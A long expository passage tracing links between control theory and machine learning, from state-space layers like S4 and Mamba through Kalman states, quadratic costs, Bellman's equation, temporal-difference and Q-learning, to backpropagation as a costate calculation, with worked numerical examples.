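y(k) = CB̄u(k) + CĀB̄u(k−1) + CĀ²B̄u(k−2) + …

Suppose the state is a single number, with Ā = 0.5 and B̄ = C = 1. The weights are then 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Inputs of 4, 0 and 2 give a last output of 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The step-by-step version passes through the states 4, 2 and 3 and gives the same result. The weights are the same at every position, so during training a computer can apply them to the entire sequence at once. When the network generates a sequence, it uses the step-by-step version, which has to store only the last state. Much of the work in S4 went into computing the weights quickly, since multiplying by Ā thousands of times is slow.

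An S4 layer runs many such models in parallel. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) describes applying a nonlinear function and a linear mixing step to their outputs, and stacking several of these layers. Gu and colleagues tested S4 on Path-X, a benchmark task with sequences of 16,384 steps. It reached 88 per cent accuracy, while all earlier models had done no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

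S4 did well on sound and images but less well on text. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, attribute this to its fixed matrices, which treat every input alike. For example, if a layer's state starts at zero and moves halfway towards each new input, the input 7 followed by two blanks, counted as zeros, leaves a state of 0.875, and so does 3.5 followed by one blank. The layer cannot ignore the blanks and keep the 7, because a step small enough to preserve old values also takes in little of any new one.

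In Mamba, B, C and the step size depend on the current input. In the simplest case the state h follows

h(t) = (1 − g(t)) h(t−1) + g(t) x(t)

where x(t) is now the input and g(t), a number between 0 and 1, is calculated from it. If g is near 1 for numbers and near 0 for blanks, the state is 7 after the 7 and still 7 after any number of blanks. A itself stays fixed, but the effective Ā varies with the step size. Mamba-2, as *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) presents it, multiplies the old state by a single decay factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input.

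Gu and Dao tested the change on a task in which a network must copy certain symbols and skip the blanks scattered among them. Replacing S4 with the input-dependent layer, with the rest of the simple network unchanged, raised accuracy from 18.3 to 97.0 per cent. The quick training method no longer worked, because the weights were not the same at every position, so they replaced it with an algorithm that keeps the state in the fastest memory of the graphics chip. Mamba also departs somewhat from Kalman's theory, since a system whose matrices depend on its input is no longer linear.

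A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3 per cent on a set of standard language tests. Pythia, a transformer family trained on the same amount of text, scored 59.1 per cent at the same size and 61.7 per cent with 6.9 billion parameters. These models were all small even at the time. A transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps the whole context and looks back at it through a mechanism called attention, so its memory use grows with the text. Gu and Dao describe Mamba's state as a compression of the context into a fixed size. This keeps memory use constant as the text grows, but a fixed number of bits cannot hold an arbitrarily long document word for word.

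Many developers have therefore mixed the two. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, Nemotron Nano 2 and Nemotron 3 Nano, all from 2025, are hybrids of Mamba and transformer layers (cited in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, 2026). So is Nemotron 3 Super of 2026, which NVIDIA presents as a model for agents (cited in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, 2026). *Mamba-3* (2026) reports good results both alone and in hybrids. Among other changes, it uses complex numbers in the state equation, so the state can rotate as well as decay. Gu and Dao had used real numbers by default and guessed that complex ones would not help with text. Most developers of the largest commercial models do not publish their designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models contain state-space layers.

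### A layer has no goal

Gu and Dao remark that "state space model" can mean almost any process with a hidden state that updates itself, from Markov decision processes in reinforcement learning to models of brain imaging data. The shared name invites confusion between a layer and an agent:

| | State-space layer | State-space model of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Summary of the input so far | Condition of the plant |
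| u | Data from the layer below | Action of the controller |
| y | Numbers for the layer above | Observation for the controller |
| Equation | Training adjusts it | Describes the plant |
| Cost | None of its own | Optional, over states and actions |

In the layer, the input u is whatever text arrives, and nothing in the equation chooses u to achieve a goal. Training the whole network minimises a loss, usually the error in predicting the next word, but this loss is not part of the layer's equation.

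*Hieros* (2023) uses state-space layers in the world model of a reinforcement-learning agent, the part that predicts what the environment will do. The layer's state should follow the environment's state, so it has to drop its record of the old episode when a new one begins. *Hieros* discusses a variant of the layer with a reset for this purpose.

van Gerven (2025), in *Neuromorphic Intelligence*, writes the agent and its environment as two coupled state equations, one for the agent's internal state and one for everything outside. In his example the environment is a particle with a position and a velocity, and the agent is a network of two model neurons that pushes it. The reward is

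r = −0.9 (position)² − 0.1 (push)²

Before learning, the particle wanders. A learning rule then changes the network's parameters to raise the reward, and the particle settles near zero. The neurons follow the same form of equation before and after learning. The reward, which van Gerven defines over the states of the agent and environment, specifies the goal.

### Paths of brain activity

Neuroscientists also use the state equation to describe recordings. The firing rates of a hundred neurons at one moment define a point in a space of a hundred dimensions, and the point traces a path as the rates change. Churchland and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), examined these paths in the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets. The responses of single neurons were complicated and hard to read as a code for direction or speed. But the neurons' combined activity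 rotated through the space during each reach, from a starting point that depended on the activity while the monkey prepared to move. An equation of the form x′ = Mx, where M produces only rotation, captured a substantial part of how the activity changed.

The recorded rates are closer to an observation y and may not be a state in Kalman's sense, because they come from a tiny fraction of the neurons in the area, which also receives input from elsewhere. One can test whether they are a state by looking for paths that meet at a point and then separate. If the inputs were the same, the rates must leave out something that affects what happens next.

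In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Oby and colleagues tested how firmly the circuit fixes these paths. They connected monkeys' motor cortex to a cursor on a screen, so that the animals could see an aspect of their own neural activity and earn a reward by changing it. The monkeys could not produce a natural sequence of activity in reverse, even when the task required it. This suggests that the paths reflect the circuit's wiring and not just the animal's habits, although the experiment does not rule out success after months of practice.

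The result is compatible with complete controllability, which requires only that a system can be driven from any state to any other by some route. The right pushes can give a cart on a track any position and velocity. But if the cart has moved right, no push can take it back through the same states in reverse order, because it would have to move left while its velocity pointed right.

*Optimal Trajectories of Brain State Transitions* (Gu, Betzel and colleagues, 2016) applied controllability to the whole brain, treating the activity of each of 234 regions as one state variable. (The first author is Shi Gu, not the Albert Gu of HiPPO and Mamba.) The model was x′ = Ax + Bu, without noise. A held the strengths of the connections between regions, taken from brain scans of 48 healthy adults and 11 people with mild brain injuries, and B selected the regions that received an input. The paper calculated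 how to move from a resting pattern to one with high activity in the visual, auditory or motor areas while minimising the sum of the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the input.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that neural activity is nonlinear, but defend their equation by arguing that simple linear models predict a significant share of the variation in brain scans. Their model also leaves out whatever produces its input, which stands for something the brain does to itself rather than for someone turning a dial, as in the two rooms. The equation as written is unstable, because connections run equally in both directions and no region acts on itself. If two such regions have a connection of strength 1, equal activity in both grows 2.7-fold in each unit of time without any input. The equation can still be used for calculations over a short interval, but it does not describe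 a brain at rest.

In *Warnings and caveats in brain controllability* (2018), Tu and colleagues criticised an earlier paper from Gu's group, which had reported that a single brain region could, in principle, control the whole network. They found that one region was not enough, and that random networks with no resemblance to a brain showed the same relation between a region's connections and its supposed role in control. Members of Gu's group defended their work in a reply.

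Part of this disagreement is about what "controllable" should mean. Suppose the second of the two rooms loses heat 0.1 per cent faster than the first. The plant now passes Kalman's test, but to bring both rooms to zero within an hour, the controller would first have to push the second room more than ten thousand degrees below the outdoor temperature. A brain network can likewise pass the test and still be impossible to control in practice.

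### The state of a language-model agent

Kalman's definition gives a way to test whether the context is the state of a language-model agent, by comparing what can happen next in two runs with the same context. With fixed weights and settings, the text so far determines the probability of every possible next word, so the context is a sufficient state for a language model on its own. It is far from minimal, because much of the text makes no difference to what follows.

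For an agent that works on software, the context is not the full state, because the agent also has an environment. If the agent edits a file and a colleague then undoes the edit, the context is the same as it would be had the colleague done nothing, but the next test gives a different result. The combined state includes the files, the running programs and the other people who can change them, so the context is at most the agent's part of it, in van Gerven's terms.

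An agent's state also depends on the software around the model. When the context gets too long, many agents replace older text with a summary. The summary then becomes the state, and any instruction it omits stops having an effect unless the agent saved a copy in a file and reads it again. A model with only Mamba layers does this compression at every token, inside the network, where a person cannot read what was lost.

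When the context includes the original instruction, the agent's goal is partly in its state. The can-collecting robot's goal, by contrast, is defined by a reward that the robot cannot change.

### What the state leaves out

A cost function depends only on the state and the action, so two situations that share both must have the same cost. In the example of the two rooms, suppose an engineer models only the meter reading, y. This is a valid state by Kalman's definition, because the current y and the future settings of the dial are enough to predict later values of y. But no cost function over y can distinguish two comfortable rooms from one that is too warm and one that is too cold, even if the engineer cares about the difference.

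The can-collecting robot has the same limitation. Its state is its battery's charge, so its designer can penalise a flat battery but not a collision with somebody in the corridor. Larger penalties would not help, because the model does not include collisions.

The limit applies to the model's state rather than to what the agent's sensors detect. The reward can come from a person who sees more than the agent does, such as someone in the corridor who presses a button whenever the robot hits them. Predicting that reward requires knowing where people are, so their position belongs to the state of the environment even though the robot does not observe it.

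A cost can also affect an omitted quantity indirectly. If collisions happen mostly when the robot searches, a penalty on searching will reduce them. But the penalty will also stop the robot from searching an empty office, and it will not prevent collisions on the way to the charger.

The usual remedy is to add more variables, so whoever chooses the state partly decides what can count as good or bad. Kalman's definition doesn't help with this choice, because it keeps only what is needed for prediction. Suppose two bicycles stand in a shed in identical condition. One was a gift and the other is stolen, but everybody involved has forgotten this. The difference doesn't affect how the bicycles will behave, so a minimal state omits it. Someone who thinks the stolen one should go back to its owner would have to add its history to the state.

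## Cost functions and value functions

Many different cost functions are possible over the same state. From about 1960, control theorists mostly used one kind. They squared each deviation and each action, weighted the squares and added them up over time. For the room with a heater and a cooler, where x is the deviation from the set point and u is the heating in one step, the total is

x(0)² + r u(0)² + x(1)² + r u(1)² + x(2)² + r u(2)² + …

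The number r sets how heavily effort counts relative to discomfort. If a plant has several state variables and actions, matrices of weights, Q and R, replace the 1 before x² and the r before u². In *Linear optimal control systems*, Kwakernaak and Sivan list quadratic criteria and the state-space description among the main characteristics of modern linear control theory.

### Why the costs are squares

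Squared costs are older than control theory. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers and surveyors fitted curves to their measurements by least squares, choosing the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. Wiener's wartime predictor minimised the average squared distance between an aircraft's predicted and actual positions. *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017) quotes Kalman as dating the quadratic control problem "in its modern form, to Wiener and Hall at about 1943".

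An anti-aircraft gunner might not have chosen to judge predictors by their mean squared error. Suppose a shell destroys a plane if it bursts within ten metres. One predictor always misses by 60 metres, and another is exact half the time and misses by 100 metres the other half. The first has the lower mean squared error, 3,600 compared with 5,000, but it never destroys the plane, while the second does so half the time.

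Squared costs were attractive mainly because they made the problem solvable. The slope of a square is a straight line, so finding the action that minimises the cost means solving a linear equation, and the best controller is linear too. The solution is also compact. A robot with six joints has a state of twelve numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint. A table of the best action for 100 values of each number would have 10²⁴ entries. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, 78 numbers describe the cost-to-go from every possible state, and the best action follows from them. Athans (1972) wrote in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem* that no existing or foreseeable computer had enough fast memory to solve realistic problems by the general method.

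Athans also gave a less obvious reason for using quadratic costs. In his procedure, the designer first writes down a cost for the real task, which is generally not quadratic, and computes an ideal path from it. The designer then uses a quadratic cost to keep the plant close to that path. The controller relies on a linear approximation of the plant, and the error in that approximation grows roughly with the square of the deviation from the path. Penalising squared deviations therefore keeps the plant where the linear model is accurate. Athans added that a designer who preferred a quadratic model of the plant should use a cubic cost.

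On this argument, the weights should be proportional to the curvature of the plant's equations. A large weight on a variable would then mean that the linear model soon becomes inaccurate when that variable deviates, and would imply nothing about how undesirable the deviation is. Someone who found only the weight matrices Q and R in an autopilot's code could not tell whether the designer chose them to reflect the linear model's inaccuracy or the undesirability of each deviation.

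### The room with a price on effort

The room is the smallest case of the linear-quadratic regulator, the controller that minimises a quadratic cost for a linear plant. Its equation is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). If the starting deviation and every action double, all later deviations double and the total cost quadruples. The lowest possible total cost from a deviation of x, the optimal cost-to-go, must therefore be Px² for some number P. It also equals the cost of the present step plus the cost-to-go from the next state, if the controller picks the best u:

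Px² = minimum over u of [ x² + ru² + P(x + u)² ]

At the minimum, the slope of the bracket with respect to u is zero:

2ru + 2P(x + u) = 0

so u = −kx, with k = P/(P + r). Putting this back into the first equation and simplifying leaves

P² = P + r

For r = 1, P is 1.618 and k is 0.618. With several variables, this equation takes a matrix form, called the Riccati equation. The table gives the result for four values of r, the weight on effort, with a starting temperature ten degrees too high.

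| r | P | Gain k | Next deviation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 3.8 | 162 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 200 |
| 10 | 3.70 | 0.27 | 7.3 | 370 |

The slope of the cost-to-go, 2Px, is the added cost per extra degree of deviation. This slope is called the costate, and Pontryagin's method calculates it directly.

The number r sets how heavily fuel use counts relative to discomfort. With r = 1, heating or cooling by one degree counts as much as leaving the room one degree off for one step. With r = 10, it counts ten times as much, so the controller takes longer to correct the same error. The designer has to choose r, because the room's equation doesn't determine it. The calculation then finds the gain.

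The thermostat with k = 0.5, which had no cost function, behaves exactly like a regulator with r = 2. Every gain between 0 and 1 is optimal for some positive r, because the equations give r = (1 − k)/k². A gain of 1.2 also brings the room to the set point, but it would require a negative r, so it is not optimal under any quadratic cost of this form that penalises both discomfort and effort.

The controller corrects the temperature gradually partly because the cost function squares its terms. Cooling by ten degrees at once adds 100r to the cost, while two steps of five degrees add 50r in total. If the cooler actually uses fuel in proportion to the degrees it removes, |x| + r|u| is a more accurate cost. Ten degrees of cooling then uses the same amount of fuel however the controller spreads it out, and delay only adds discomfort. The best gain is therefore 1, whatever the weight r on fuel.

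Athans reported that designers relied on experience and repeated simulations to choose the weights, that some aerospace engineers had rules of thumb, and that there was no universally agreed method. A larger weight on the state makes the system faster, and a larger weight on the action makes it slower. Bernhard and Deschamps describe a similar practice in macroeconomics, where one author used a quadratic cost to control a model of the Italian economy, a 20-dimensional problem with three or four policy instruments. They say these economists care more about finding policies that produce satisfactory behaviour than about minimising a particular cost. In such work, designers use the cost function to adjust the controller and judge the result by the paths it produces.

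### Bellman's equation

Splitting the total into the cost now and the cost-to-go afterwards, as in the room example, works for any sum of costs or rewards. Bellman (1954) based his method on this split in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*. Finding the best sequence of decisions by comparing them all quickly becomes impractical, since three choices at each of 20 steps already make about 3.5 billion sequences. Bellman pointed out that a decision maker only needs a rule that gives the next decision from the current state, not the whole sequence in advance.

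Bellman's principle of optimality states that in an optimal policy, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it leads to. If they were not, one could replace them with better ones and improve the total reward. This argument assumes that the total is a sum, or something else that always improves when its later part improves, and that the state contains everything about the past that affects later rewards and transitions.

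Let V(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s. For a process with chance transitions, the principle gives Bellman's equation:

V(s) = maximum over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state) ]

Here a is the action, R is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. If the number of steps is fixed, one can compute V for the last step first and work backwards. With 100 states, the problem with three choices at each of 20 steps then takes 6,000 action evaluations instead of billions.

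One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a delicate mining machine. Suppose each mine holds 100 kilograms of gold. In Anaconda, the machine has a 0.9 probability of surviving the day and extracting a tenth of the gold. In Bonanza, it has a 0.6 probability of surviving and extracting half. If it breaks, it extracts nothing and is lost. The expected yield on the first day is 30 kilograms in Bonanza and only 9 in Anaconda. But over two days, the expected yield is 30 + 0.6 × 9 = 35.4 kilograms with Bonanza first and 9 + 0.9 × 30 = 36 with Anaconda first. Both orders leave the same gold in the ground and the same chance of a working machine, so Anaconda should come first.

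Bellman's solution divides the expected gain at each mine by the chance of losing the machine there, which gives 90 for Anaconda and 75 for Bonanza. He noted that such a simple rule fails in more complicated problems, where one must solve the equation itself.

### Howard's policy iteration and the discount factor

*A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) applied dynamic programming to a factory machine that produces defective items or breaks down as its parts age. The state is the number of items the machine has made since each part's last inspection. At each stage the owner can continue production, inspect parts or replace them. Each choice has a cost and leads to the next state with known probabilities. This is a Markov decision process, the model that most of reinforcement learning now uses. According to Klein (2007), dynamic programming took shape in military decision science between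 the late 1940s and the 1960s. *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* (Howard, 1964) listed maintenance, replacement, marketing, finance and inventory control as uses for models of this kind. A firm can put a price on most of these outcomes, and its costs need not be quadratic.

Working backwards requires a last step, which some problems, such as running a factory, may not have. In *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, Howard (1960) introduced policy iteration for this case and applied it to taxi driving, baseball and car replacement. The method alternates between value determination, which computes the value function of the current policy, and policy improvement, which picks the action in each state that would be best if the current policy were followed from the next step on. Each round finds a better policy until no better one exists. With finitely many states and actions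 there are finitely many policies, so the method ends with an optimal one.

The method also works for the room. With r = 1 and a starting gain of 1, the cost of using that gain forever is 2x². If this is the cost-to-go from the next state, the best action uses a gain of 2/(2 + 1), or 0.667. Using the new gain forever has a cost of 1.625x², which leads to a gain of 0.619 in the second round, close to the optimum of 0.618. Starting with a gain of 2.2 would fail, because the room's temperature would diverge and the cost would be infinite.

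Bellman had already suggested improving policies directly and called it approximation in policy space. Howard (2002) recalled that he didn't know of this work when he wrote his thesis in 1957, although his adviser may have passed on the idea.

The discount factor is another way to keep the infinite sum finite. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell describes a process that pays an income each day. He values one unit of income n days ahead at βⁿ, where β is his symbol for γ. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps away is worth about 35 now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10. The room doesn't need discounting, because its costs shrink as it settles.

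The discount factor γ can change which action is best. An agent that can have 1 now or 2 in five steps should wait if γ is 0.9, since the later reward is then worth 1.18, but not if γ is 0.8, since it is then worth 0.66. A firm can take its discount factor from the interest rate. The designer of the can-collecting robot has no such rate and usually picks a number that makes the calculation or the learning work. That choice also determines how much the future counts, which some critics of discounting consider a moral question.

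### When an optimal controller is also stable

For the regulator, the optimal cost-to-go can serve as a Lyapunov function to prove that the optimal controller stabilises the plant, which minimising a cost does not guarantee in general. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and never rises as the controlled system moves, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. If it falls at every step by an amount that is zero only at the target, the system must approach the target.

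In the room with r = 1, the cost-to-go from a deviation of ten degrees is 161.8. The first step costs 100 for the deviation and 38.2 for the cooling, leaving 23.6, which is the cost-to-go from the next deviation, 3.82 degrees. At each step the function falls by the cost of that step, which is positive until the room reaches the set point. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, present this as the point where the two fields meet, because the same function measures performance and certifies stability.

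The result depends on what the cost includes. Kalman's three-variable system, described earlier, has a growing variable x₃ that doesn't affect the output y. If the cost is y² + u² and the first two variables start at zero, the optimal control is u = 0 and the total cost is zero, however large x₃ becomes. In Bernhard and Deschamps's account of Kalman's theorem, controllability ensures that an optimal controller exists, but ensuring that this controller is stable also requires the system to be observable through the output in the cost.

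Discounting weakens the connection too. Take a vat of chemicals that gives off heat, so that a deviation grows by a fifth at each step unless the controller counteracts it:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t)

With r = 10 and no discounting, the optimal gain is 0.49 and each step multiplies the deviation by 0.71. With a discount factor of 0.5, the optimal gain is only 0.14 and each step multiplies the deviation by 1.06. The temperature diverges even though the controller is optimal, because later costs count for so little. The cost-to-go rises from 273 to 304 in the first step, so it is no longer a Lyapunov function.

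A discount factor of 0.5 is extreme. At 0.9, the optimal controller stabilises this vat however heavily the cost function penalises effort, but with a heavy enough penalty it would still fail to stabilise a vat whose state grows by 5 per cent per step without control.

Many reward functions have no target state for the agent to stabilise around. The can-collecting robot earns its reward by alternating between searching, which runs down its battery, and recharging, so it would do badly if it settled in one place. Its value function rises when it recharges and falls when it works. This function can still be used to rank policies, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid bad states.

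### Learning a value function without a model

Bellman's and Howard's methods require the probability of every transition. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recounts how his student Robert Crites tried to control four simulated lifts in a ten-storey building. The system had more than 10²² states. Barto tried to write down its transition probabilities but found this very difficult, because they depended on interactions among passengers, buttons and moving lifts. The program could learn without these probabilities, using the sequence of states that the simulation produced. After 60,000 hours of simulated operation, which took four days of computing, its policy did better in simulation than the best existing rules that Barto's group knew of.

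Temporal-difference learning estimates a value function from such samples. After each move from state s to state s′ with reward R, it changes the estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ R + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old prediction and a new one based on slightly more information. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap each update closes. Richard Sutton developed these methods in the 1980s, and neuroscientists later compared the error with the activity of dopamine neurons.

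In one example, an agent always moves from state A to B to C and receives a reward of 1 when it leaves C. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. All estimates start at zero, and α is 0.5.

| After pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

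On the second pass, the agent moves from B to C without a reward. The estimate for C is 0.5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(B) rises by half of that, to 0.225. Each pass extends the reward's effect on the estimates back by one state. A learner that experiences events in order can therefore use Bellman's equation by making repeated forward passes instead of calculating backward.

Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s had used a similar idea, adjusting its score for a position to match the score of later positions. Barto found no sign in Samuel's or Bellman's publications that either knew of the other's work.

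A value function alone does not tell an agent what to do, since choosing an action requires knowing where each action leads. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, avoids this by storing a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state, the expected total reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose that in C the agent can go forward, with an estimate of 0.5, or turn back, with an estimate of 0.2. When it arrives from B, the estimate for going forward from B changes from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The update uses the higher of the two estimates in C, even if the agent then turns back as an experiment. The agent can therefore learn the best policy while following another one, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state and gradually lowers the learning rate. To use what it has learned,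 it picks the action with the highest estimate, which requires no model of the plant.

A table of state values is impractical for a game such as backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states in the form that Gerald Tesauro used. Barto's group estimated in the 1990s that a single sweep of dynamic programming through them would take over a thousand years. Tesauro's program TD-Gammon combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network that estimated the value of positions it had never seen. It trained only on positions that came up in games against itself, and after more than a million games it played close to the level of the strongest human players.

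Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that learning from samples instead of a model converges more slowly than dynamic programming, and that it has no general guarantee of finding the best policy except in problems small enough to tabulate. It can settle on a poor policy without warning. In Rawat's simulations, dynamic programming generally matched or beat the learning methods wherever it was feasible.

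The learner still needs a source of reward. Barto distinguishes a reward from the error signal that trains most neural networks. Computing an error means comparing an output with the correct one, which somebody has to know. Giving a reward only requires judging the result, as a film critic can dislike a film without knowing how to make a better one. Q-learning replaces knowledge of the plant with experience, but it takes the reward as given, much as Bellman judged a policy by a "preassigned criterion". It cannot check whether the reward expresses what the designer intended.

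### Stability or maximum return

Vernade and colleagues, who include researchers from both fields, argue that control theory and reinforcement learning use the same mathematics for different purposes. Reinforcement learning is almost synonymous with seeking the highest return. Control engineers have historically put stability first, because a controller for a real aircraft or chemical plant, unlike a program in a simulator, must not fail while it is learning.

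John Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978), which Vernade and colleagues mention, shows that an optimal regulator has no guaranteed margin of tolerance for modelling error when it has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

Control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers therefore accept different evidence. Control theorists usually have to prove that the system stays within safe bounds, often with a Lyapunov function. The proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, but the real plant may not fit them. Reinforcement learning researchers more often report scores on standard tasks, which don't depend on such assumptions but cover only the conditions tested.

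Vernade and colleagues compare the approaches on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. A reinforcement learning program gets a reward for speed and works out for itself how to run. A control engineer would instead specify a path for each joint angle and build a controller that follows it. The tutorial does this with model-reference adaptive control, in which the designer chooses a well-behaved model system and the controller adjusts its gains until the plant, here the robot, responds as the model does. The rule for adjusting the gains comes from a Lyapunov function that combines the tracking error with the error in the gains. The gains need not reach their ideal values, because the controller only has to follow the path, not identify the plant.

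In one test, the friction in a simulated joint-like system suddenly falls to a hundredth of its earlier level. The adaptive controller quickly changes its gains and keeps following the path.

The tutorial then combines the methods. A policy trained on reward through reinforcement learning does the high-level planning for running fast, while adaptive low-level controllers handle the tracking by correcting deviations from a reference, as a thermostat does. Vernade and colleagues report that the combination performs well and keeps adapting when the robot's dynamics change.

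## Backpropagation as an optimal control calculation

TD-Gammon learned backgammon by adjusting the weights of a neural network, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units after it. After every game position, the program used backpropagation to calculate which way to move each weight, and by how much. By the early 1960s, aerospace engineers had solved much the same problem for flight paths, calculating how a small change in steering at one moment would alter the end of the flight.

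### The costate and Pontryagin's conditions

Suppose a plant starts at x(0) and runs for N steps under a planned series of actions. Its total cost is

J = c(x(0), u(0)) + … + c(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + φ(x(N))

where φ (phi) is a cost on the final state. The costate at step k, written λ(k), is the rate at which J changes if something nudges x(k) slightly and the later actions stay as planned. If λ(k) is 3, raising x(k) by 0.01 raises the total cost by about 0.03. Engineers also call it the adjoint. On an optimal path it equals the slope of the optimal cost-to-go, because readjusting the later actions after a tiny nudge saves almost nothing.

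The last costate is simply the slope of φ at the final state. An earlier nudge changes the cost of its own step and also changes the next state, whose effect on the total is λ(k+1). Therefore

λ(k) = ∂c/∂x + λ(k+1) × ∂f/∂x

where ∂c/∂x is the rate at which c changes with x while u stays fixed. The same reasoning gives the effect of changing an action:

∂J/∂u(k) = ∂c/∂u + λ(k+1) × ∂f/∂u

If nothing limits the actions, an optimal plan must make this slope zero at every step. In discrete form, Pontryagin's conditions consist of this requirement, the state equation run forward from x(0), and the costate equation run backward from x(N).

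Pontryagin's own principle is for continuous time and is stronger. It combines the cost and the dynamics into one quantity, the Hamiltonian, H = c + λf, and requires the action at every moment to minimise H over all permitted actions. (It is usually called the maximum principle because the action maximises H under the opposite sign convention.) The minimisation requirement matters when actions have limits. For example, a rocket's best thrust may be full thrust, where the slope of H isn't zero but the engine can't go any higher. In discrete time, the zero-slope condition still holds, but the minimisation requirement needs extra assumptions.

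### A chain of two layers

*Backpropagation Formula* (2021) shows how to treat a neural network as such a plant. The input is x(0), each layer's output is the next state, and each layer's weights are the action at that step. The final cost is the loss, which measures how far the output is from the right answer. The cost c at each layer is usually zero, though many developers add a small penalty on large weights, like the penalty on effort in the room example.

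The smallest useful example has two layers with one weight each:

x₁ = w₁x₀

x₂ = w₂x₁

loss = ½(x₂ − y)²

Let x₀ = 1, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and y = 5. The forward pass gives x₁ = w₁x₀ = 2 and x₂ = w₂x₁ = 6, so the loss ½(x₂ − y)² is 0.5. The backward pass starts with the slope of the loss with respect to x₂, which is λ₂ = x₂ − y = 1. The costate equation then gives λ₁ = λ₂w₂ = 3. The gradient of the loss with respect to each weight is the costate after its layer times the state before it, so it is λ₁x₀ = 3 for w₁ and λ₂x₁ = 2 for w₂.

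| Layer | Weight | Output | Costate | Gradient of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

A direct check agrees. Raising w₁ to 2.01 makes the output 6.03 and the loss 0.5305, an increase of about three times 0.01.

This backward pass is backpropagation, and the "error signals" in neural network textbooks are costates. The method moves each weight a small step against its gradient and then repeats both passes, rather than solving Pontryagin's zero-slope condition. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 1.7 and 2.8, the output 4.76 and the loss 0.029. With a rate of 0.5 instead, the weights become 0.5 and 2, the output falls to 1 and the loss rises to 8.

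A network can also have zero gradients and still be bad. If both weights are zero, the output is zero and the loss is 12.5, but both gradients are zero too, so training never changes the weights. Starting from small random weights avoids this.

In a real network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a curve, traditionally the S-shaped sigmoid. This also multiplies the costate by the slope of the curve, which for the sigmoid is at most a quarter. In a chain of ten such units with weights of 1, the costate at the first is at most about four millionths of the costate at the last, so training barely changes the early layers. The costate decays like the state of a stable linear system, but backward, from the last layer to the first.

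Connections can also skip layers, so one variable can affect another by several routes. The backward pass adds up the effects along all of them. *Backpropagation Through Time* (Werbos, 1990) gives the example z₂ = 4z₁ and z₃ = 3z₁ + 5z₂. The direct effect of z₁ on z₃ is 3, but the total effect is 3 + 5 × 4 = 23, because z₁ also acts through z₂.

Backpropagation's practical advantage is speed. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to read text aloud, had 18,629 weights. Estimating the gradients by nudging each weight separately would have taken 18,629 extra runs for every example, whereas one backward pass gives them all. According to the historical essay *backstory of backpropagation*, Marvin Minsky had earlier built a learning machine that estimated one derivative at a time, and it didn't work.

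### Who got it from whom

In *Gradient Theory of Optimal Flight Paths* (1960), Henry Kelley of Grumman Aircraft looked for the fastest path for a solar-sail spacecraft from Earth's orbit to that of Mars. He started with a suboptimal path and improved it repeatedly by following the gradient. Arthur Bryson and his colleagues independently developed a similar method at about the same time, and applied it to problems such as how an interceptor should climb to reach a given altitude soonest. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus, who worked with Bellman, derived such gradients using only the chain rule.

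Neural networks were a short step from here, and *backstory of backpropagation* discusses why the early network researchers didn't take it. One reason was that they used McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron, whose output is either 0 or 1. The output jumps at a threshold, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the costate vanishes. Bernard Widrow, who trained single-layer networks by gradient descent around 1960, spent years trying to train two layers of these units and failed. The essay also suggests that network researchers may have wanted to distance themselves from cybernetics, and therefore from control theory, but ranks this as the least likely of its explanations.

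Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation for networks at Harvard around 1971, and said that he got to it by trying to put Freud's notion of psychic energy into equations. He had studied some control theory, and Yu-Chi Ho, who wrote a standard textbook on optimal control with Bryson, sat on his committee. Ho should have recognised the idea if it had come from control theory, but in Werbos's account he was sceptical and asked for theorems. In *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model* (1988), Werbos traced the method to numerical analysis and statistics. The method was first used in practice in 1974, in a model for predicting nationalism.

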